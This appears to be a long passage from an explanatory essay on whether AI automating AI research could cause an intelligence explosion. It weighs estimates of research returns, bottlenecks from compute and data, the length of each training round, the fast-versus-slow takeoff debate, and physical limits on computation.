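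Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

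The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is hard to reconcile with the usual duplication of work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The calculation also starts at today's pace, although suddenly adding millions of automated researchers might immediately increase it.

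If we carry the arithmetic further than Chan and colleagues do, using their values, the first thousandfold rise in efficiency takes about 18 months, the next five weeks, and the third less than three days. The model therefore produces something like a sudden singularity, but only after AI software has become a million times more efficient. By comparison, Gundlach and his colleagues accounted for a total gain of about seven-thousandfold between 2012 and 2023. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how much progress will be possible before then. They add that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than the growth in question.

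### More researchers or better ones

The standard equation measures all research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does a task better or uses less computing to do it. An explosion requires each to improve fast enough, however fast the other improves. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds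 of task, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover them all and the automated workforce does not grow.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold.

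Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to extra computing power. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

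The uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, which came out as follows:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
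| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Faster growth in time horizons would therefore make little difference to the outcome, even though such growth attracts far more attention than the cost of running AI.

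Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. A study of the prices of openly available models estimates it at 1.17 a year, which would make the efficiency returns 1.36. Gundlach's scale-independent estimate is 0.09 a year, which would make the returns about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

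Tadepalli's measure of capability has the weaknesses of METR's tasks, which may not resemble real research. His model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some of the tasks. In it, an AI with far better research judgement than any person counts only as more efficient. Chan and colleagues cite a more general result by Tom Davidson and others, in which automation that spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even though some tasks always remain to be automated. Neither piece of work identifies those tasks, and there is little direct evidence about how much they would slow research down.

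### Whether experiments would run short of chips

Most ideas in AI research need to be tested on chips. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run automated researchers but not the chips those researchers would need for their experiments. If an automated workforce grew a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

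How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it does not. With more time to think, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn as much from ten as they used to learn from a hundred, or they might have a thousand promising ideas and no way to find out which work.

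Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If a laboratory in which labour and computing matter equally got a million times as much labour but no more chips, its effective research effort would rise about 250,000-fold with σ = 2, but would not quite double with σ = 0.5.

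*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips for experiments puts a ceiling on research effort, and even an r of 1.9 would not be enough. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

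To estimate σ, they collected figures on wages, staff, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory switches heavily towards computing when researchers become relatively more expensive, the two are probably substitutes. Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes.

The other version allows for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. What counts then is how many experiments of nearly full size a laboratory can run, or

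number of experiments ∝ research compute / compute for training a frontier model

With this measure, σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions because the same history has two explanations. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories bought much more computing power for each researcher. They may have done so because cheap computing could replace expensive labour. But frontier models also grew, so a full-sized experiment became more expensive even as each unit of computing became cheaper. Laboratories may instead have bought more computing power because their researchers could not do useful work without it.

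The data are too weak to decide between these explanations, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

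The more optimistic estimate is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the main version gave a σ of 0.89, slightly below 1.

Better algorithms would not remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training frontier models in the same proportion, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. Replacing large experiments with small ones would help more. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand tests in place of one. But an improvement of that kind helps only once. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

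Researchers can already predict some properties of large models by training very small ones, as Chan and colleagues point out, and more research could plausibly improve these predictions. But they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever-larger scales, and they call the evidence mixed. Of the four frictions, this one seems most likely to stop an explosion even if AI can do all the research.

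Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Data

Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

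A shortage of data is more likely to make progress uneven than to stop AI from getting better at AI research. Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In other fields, feedback may depend on slow or expensive physical work, such as biology experiments.

### How strong the loop is today

Most estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also examine the loop as it is now, with people still in it. They call it self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure AI's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

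They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and the resources going into research have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a Claude model released in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, but even a fourfold increase leaves the loop well short of the threshold.

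In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from the same model, writing that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, this would mean that the 16 points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is a reasonable guess, given how much of AI research is not programming and how often people overestimate the time AI saves them. Naam also says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

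Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists among Naam's main points that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Later evidence has weakened this argument. In November, six weeks after Naam's essay, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before. Smith quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and its confident conclusion that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR measured capability with Anthropic's own index instead of a public one.

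But an acceleration may not sustain itself. A new tool can double a research team's speed once without causing any further speedup. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more resources. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This growing difficulty makes an explosion less likely, but as with computer chips, it does not by itself put r below 1.

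The weakness of today's loop is also poor evidence of how strong a fully automated one would be. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more to research than the last, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Naam's figure and Ho and Whitfill's estimates can both be right, because Naam describes a loop in which people do most of the difficult work, and Ho and Whitfill's figures matter once AI does all of it.

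A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that process to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast on that chip. During a spurt, progress could accelerate just as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion, and the two would be hard to tell apart until the easy improvements ran out.

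## How short each round of improvement can become

A feedback loop can accelerate for years before it produces anything dramatic, because finding, building and checking each improvement takes time. A sudden singularity requires the whole rise from AGI to vast superintelligence to happen within days or weeks. Whether that is possible depends on the *generation time*, Ord's term for how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to make.

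### What each speed of takeoff requires

Of Bostrom's three classes of takeoff, only the fast kind (minutes to days), or a moderate one (months or years) at its very quickest, would count as a sudden singularity. Suppose that the rise is a thousandfold on whatever scale one prefers. That takes 10 rounds if each round doubles capability, and 73 if each adds 10 percent. The rounds would then have these average lengths:

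| Takeoff | Length of the whole rise | Each round, if it doubles capability | Each round, if it adds 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30 years | 3 years | 5 months |
| Moderate | 1 year | 5 weeks | 5 days |
| Fast | 2 days | 4.8 hours | 39 minutes |

The best-known accounts of a sudden singularity rely on rounds of improvement getting shorter. Early rounds could take months and the last ones minutes.

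### Why no fixed round leads to infinity

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that real improvement comes in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound from the loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises about every tenth of a second. There is no need to model steps that short, but a step in AI development can last months.

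Let A_n be the capability of AI after n rounds, and let f(A_n) be the gain from the next round. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If A starts at 1 and each round adds f(A) = A^2 to it, the first values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is the stepwise counterpart of the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A^2, whose solution from the same start reaches infinity after one unit of time. If a round takes one unit, the stepwise version has only reached 2 by then. It grows extremely fast afterwards, but it is finite after any number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number.

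If every round of improvement takes the same time, no gain per round is large enough to produce a mathematical singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as an hour.

If the rounds can shrink towards zero, the outcome depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, and so do the next four, and the next eight, so the total grows without limit and the infinitely many rounds never finish. If they last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them fit into one year. Ord's theorem states that a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

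1. The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before that date.

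Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every round but never reaches infinity, because its rounds shrink only as 1/n. Another loop reaches infinity even though its gains dwindle as 1/n, because its rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. If its first round takes a year, it gets there after about a century.

The theorem makes a mathematical singularity much less likely than the continuous models suggest, but it does not rule out a sudden rise. In the example with f(A) = A^2, capability passes three million in five rounds. That takes five days if each round lasts a day, and 15 months if each lasts three months. How sudden the rise is depends on how short the shortest round is and how much one round can add.

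Doubling times can hide how long each round of improvement takes. One-second rounds that each double capability give the same doubling time as two-second rounds that each quadruple it. If the gains grow from round to round, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes three months. Using Chan and colleagues' values, the third thousandfold rise in software efficiency takes less than three days, which would require either rounds of a few hours or a single round that brought many doublings.

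The growth rate of intelligence could also keep rising without intelligence becoming infinite at any date. If some measure of it grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, then by Ord's formula its size after t months would be e^(0.05t^2) times the starting value, or about 1,300 times after a year.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The classic example of rounds that shrink fast enough comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years while humans do the research. Then AI takes over the research and runs on the computers it improves. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

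2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

| Doubling | How long it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 times |
| Second | 1 year | 4 times |
| Third | 6 months | 8 times |
| Tenth | 1.4 days | About 1,000 times |
| Twentieth | 2 minutes | About 1 million times |

The first thousandfold gain takes almost four years, and the next takes less than a day and a half. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if computers don't double in speed each round. If the nth generation is n^2 times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years when the first takes two, but if it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

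The series stops being believable well before the tenth doubling, which would require a chip twice as fast to be designed, manufactured and installed within 34 hours. Faster thinking shortens the design work but does little to speed up the machines that etch the silicon.

Solomonoff's own model was more cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that a steady budget buys artificial researchers who make the cost fall faster. He calculated that the size of the research community would reach infinity after 4.6, 11 or 21.5 years, depending on the budget. He added that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop holding near that point. For the 11-year case, he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

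### How long rounds take today

AI can improve AI through several loops, and Ord estimates that their rounds range from seconds to decades. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Designing a better method for pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Building a chip factory that uses existing techniques takes years, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, would take decades.

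The shortest rounds of improvement change the system least. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably find some improvements, but the underlying model stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Further training of an existing model can change more. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, both for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

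Pretraining, one part of the loop, has taken about three months for a leading model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had been growing by about 1.4 times a year since 2020.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Epoch AI puts it at about nine months. With algorithms improving threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys growing 1.35-fold, the limit works out as

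1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

Faster progress would shorten the rounds. If algorithms improved at ten times the present rate, the same formula would give a limit of about one month. Developers would have good reason to shorten their runs, but a month is still far longer than the hours that a fast takeoff requires.

The final training run is only part of a round of improvement. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe it as the last step after running experiments at various scales, generating artificial data, and training models that are not released. Liu and colleagues add that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one quicker, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise. It takes time to test whether a new model is better than the old one and whether it is safe to let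 it build the next.

### Trading better models for shorter training

If an advance halves the computing needed to train a model, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines how this choice would affect an intelligence explosion.

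Davidson's best guess is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Allowing for retraining raises this to six, because one extra doubling is spent on halving the training time. Progress would still accelerate, but about 20 percent more slowly. The extra doubling would matter much more if the pace otherwise doubled with every doubling of software efficiency, because it would then take two doublings instead of one.

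This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a case in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months from full automation until software in the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
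|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months, unless training runs had already become much shorter or large gains came without retraining, such as from better tools and more efficient ways to run a model. Even the extreme assumptions in the bottom row produce an explosion too slow to count as a sudden singularity. The model's final stage is also optimistic, because software can reach infinity only if rounds shrink to nothing, and Ord expects training times to stop falling at some minimum.

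Nobody has established what that minimum is. A 90-day training run would take one day if training became 90 times as efficient and the company used the whole gain for speed. That is only about six and a half doublings of efficiency, so one-day rounds are conceivable. But the company would have to give up a great deal of capability for speed, and its tests and experiments would have to be just as quick.

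### From human speed to machine speed

If rounds have a minimum length and each improves AI by the same percentage, the growth rate eventually stops rising. Ord finds this plausible and describes the path in phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
2. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
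3. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth levels off.

Suppose capability doubles once a year in phase 0, and automation gradually reduces the doubling time to one month in phase 1. Phase 1 would look like the beginning of a mathematical singularity, because the growth rate would rise twelvefold. Phase 2 would then bring a thousandfold rise every ten months for as long as it lasted. That would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, but people would have months to notice it. A thousandfold rise in a week would require a doubling time of less than 17 hours.

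Ord's argument for a minimum is a judgement about how engineering works, and he offers no measurements to support it. He also warns that measurements taken during phase 1 could not show where the growth would end, because whether a process reaches infinity depends on its whole course, including the part nobody has seen yet.

### How much progress could fit into a year

The most detailed attempt to put probabilities on these speeds is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their model begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. The model has four main inputs:

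| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first input shows how much speed is lost to bottlenecks. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share a fixed supply of chips. Having researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Together, these changes provide 900 times the labour but make progress only about 15 times as fast. Estimates that drew on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median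 of 8 to be cautious, since weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

The simulation repeatedly draws its inputs at random and calculates how long each doubling of software takes. With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 11 days, compared with three months at the pace assumed for recent years. The next is about 3 percent shorter. The returns fall a little with every doubling and reach zero at the limit, so in the median case progress starts to slow a sixth of the way to the limit.

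| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the figures for one year to 60 and 20 percent and advise readers not to trust the exact numbers. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. They equate those three years with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

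Including retraining changes the forecast little, because the model assumes that training runs shorten in step with progress. The chance of ten years of progress happening in one year rises to 32 percent in a version where AI takes over the research gradually instead of all at once, but that version also uses more optimistic inputs.

Thirty years of progress in one year would need a gain of 30 orders of magnitude, and the model allows at most 16. The paper therefore rules it out unless AI discovers a fundamentally different way to make progress. The estimate of the limit involves a lot of guesswork, so the gap between 16 and 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also says that a model built on smooth trends underestimates the chances of both a paradigm change and an early stall.

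Even the fast cases take time. In the median case, the first doubling alone takes longer than Bostrom's fast takeoff. If all four inputs have their most explosive values, software improves a thousandfold in about 11 days, which would be a sudden singularity if capability kept pace. But that combination is very unlikely even within the model, and it would require several new generations of AI in less than two weeks, when training one takes months.

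*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a simpler objection, that scientific and engineering projects do not work on timescales of hours or days. This is true of human projects, but much of their time goes on thinking, typing and meetings, which AI could make hundreds of times faster. The stronger objection is that faster thinking does not directly speed up the rest of the work. An experiment that takes a week on all of a company's chips still takes a week, until somebody finds a way to learn the same thing from a smaller one.

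### Jumps and smooth progress

Even if a new system takes months to train, the rise could still be sudden if one training run produced nearly all of it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how likely such a jump is in a series of blog posts, which they later published as a book.

Hanson started from the idea that some tools help to improve others, which may in turn help to improve the first. When these cycles are short and strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, but he observed that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end soon. Ord expected something similar of an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Hanson also doubted that a single project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

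Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would be different because it would improve the designer as well as the tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he argued that if Intel's engineers had to go back to the computers of 1998, it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall to its 1998 rate. If he was right, faster computers were only a modest part of what drove the industry, which is another reason not to treat Intel as a model for a fully automated loop. In a later work that Forethought quotes, Yudkowsky predicted an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", which covers both a moderate takeoff and a sudden singularity.

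In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defined the opposing view in a way that people can test. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, several times faster than today, so even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. He argues that because many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version first, and it will already have large effects.

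Yudkowsky's best counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work constantly on the abilities they want. His reply is good for abilities that developers can measure and sell, but weaker for an ability that nobody recognises as important until a system has it.

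The research group AI Impacts searched the history of several dozen technological trends for sudden jumps. It found about ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives. Such jumps are therefore rare, and they can come after years of visible preparation, as the jump to nuclear weapons did.

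Progress since the debate has looked more like what Christiano expected. AI systems that do part of the research came before any that can do all of it, and METR's time horizons have lengthened from one model to the next without a leap from minutes to months. They have also been lengthening faster, which fits a gradual acceleration better than a sudden jump or a constant pace. Christiano's economic test is still undecided because the world economy still takes about two decades to double.

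This record is weaker evidence about the final step to full automation. By Amdahl's law, going from 90 to 99 percent automation can make research ten times faster, so research could speed up suddenly even if AI's share of the work rose smoothly. Yudkowsky could then be right about the effects even if Christiano is right about the capabilities, although training runs and experiments would still limit how sudden the speedup could be.

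### Ten times faster without a singularity

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement could be dangerous despite the theorem. Let A(t) be the path that AI would follow if people did all the research. If automation makes all of this research ten times faster, the path becomes A(10t). The curve has the same shape, with no singularity and no further acceleration, but a decade of progress happens every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match. People who would have had a year's warning of a problem would have about five weeks.

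## What physics and computational complexity allow

Faster research would also bring AI to any physical limit sooner. How much the limits matter depends on how far they are above today's machines and how quickly people or AI can build hardware that approaches them. Progress could be slow even if the limits are very high.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit in a computer's memory is a physical object that can be in either of two states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. At the level of individual particles, the laws of physics never lose such a distinction, so it has to go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy is

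E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026, can supply its computers with 946 megawatts. At Landauer's limit, that would pay for

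(9.46 × 10^8 joules per second) / (2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit) ≈ 3.3 × 10^29 bit erasures per second

The real machine does far less. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a standard of comparison. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the whole site performs about 1.1 × 10^21. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes in 32 bits and outputs 16, so it loses at least 16. If intermediate steps bring the loss to 20 bits, the same electricity could power 1.6 × 10^28 operations a second, about 15 million times as many.

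The human brain is only a little closer to the limit than the chip is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10^15 operations a second, the same as one H100. The H100 uses 700 watts and the brain about 20, which makes the brain 35 times as efficient. Nobody knows exactly how to count a brain's operations, so this figure could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

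Brains are more efficient than data centres and obey the same physics, so chips are still a long way from the physical limit. *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, an engineer's blog post, instead takes this gap as a hint that AI may be hitting fundamental physical limits.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back loses nothing, since flipping it again restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps like this one, and so could in principle avoid the limit. In practice, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, every computer makes errors, and removing them means erasing bits. Erasing a bit quickly takes more energy than Landauer's minimum.

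### The limits of silicon

Conventional chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient they can become. (CMOS is the standard way of building silicon chips.) Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

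Here Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N is the number of transistors switched (and of wires charged) per operation, C is the wires' capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut the energy lost in the wires to a quarter, but below about 0.1 volts transistors become too unreliable for complex circuits.

Ho and his colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew values at random. Their central estimate is that silicon can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take roughly a factor of five.

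| System | 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Human brain (very rough) | 5 × 10^13 |
| Best conventional silicon chip | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Landauer's limit, with 20 erasures per operation | 1.7 × 10^19 |

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware doubles about every two years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 16 years. Improving efficiency beyond that would require a different technology, such as reversible circuits or computing with light, which the estimate leaves out.

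The silicon limit would eventually limit how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costs about $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing can therefore reduce the total a great deal, but once electricity is the main cost, computation can get cheaper only if electricity gets cheaper or chips use less of it.

### Limits on speed and distance

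Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can compute. A system with average energy E needs a certain minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and so it can perform at most

2E/(πħ) operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and turns all its mass into usable energy, E = mc^2. The result is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier arrived at 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure, by an argument that critics thought misread the uncertainty principle.

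Such a laptop would be unusable, because its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees and correcting its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the bound on its speed a thousandfold for parallel computation and a billionfold for computation one step at a time.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Energy and heat will therefore stop progress long before Lloyd's bounds do, unless engineers can make nearly every operation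 reversible.

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a computer can work together. In one tick of an H100's clock, light travels only 16 centimetres. A signal takes about 6,000 ticks to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, so its chips have to do a lot of work between messages. This makes some computations hard to speed up by adding chips, since each step has to wait for the one before. But the speed of light gives little reason to expect AI to stop near human level, because signals in the brain are much slower. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second, and light could cross 300 kilometres in the time one takes to cross a brain.

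### How much room is left

Forethought combines limits of this kind to estimate how far AI could advance. It measures progress in effective compute and considers how far software, chip technology and the number of chips could each raise it.

The software estimate starts from a forecast that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. That is 100,000 times the figure for human learning, which suggests that training could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more because brains are probably far from the best possible learners. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the information they learn from could be much better, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The middle of the resulting range is 12 orders of magnitude.

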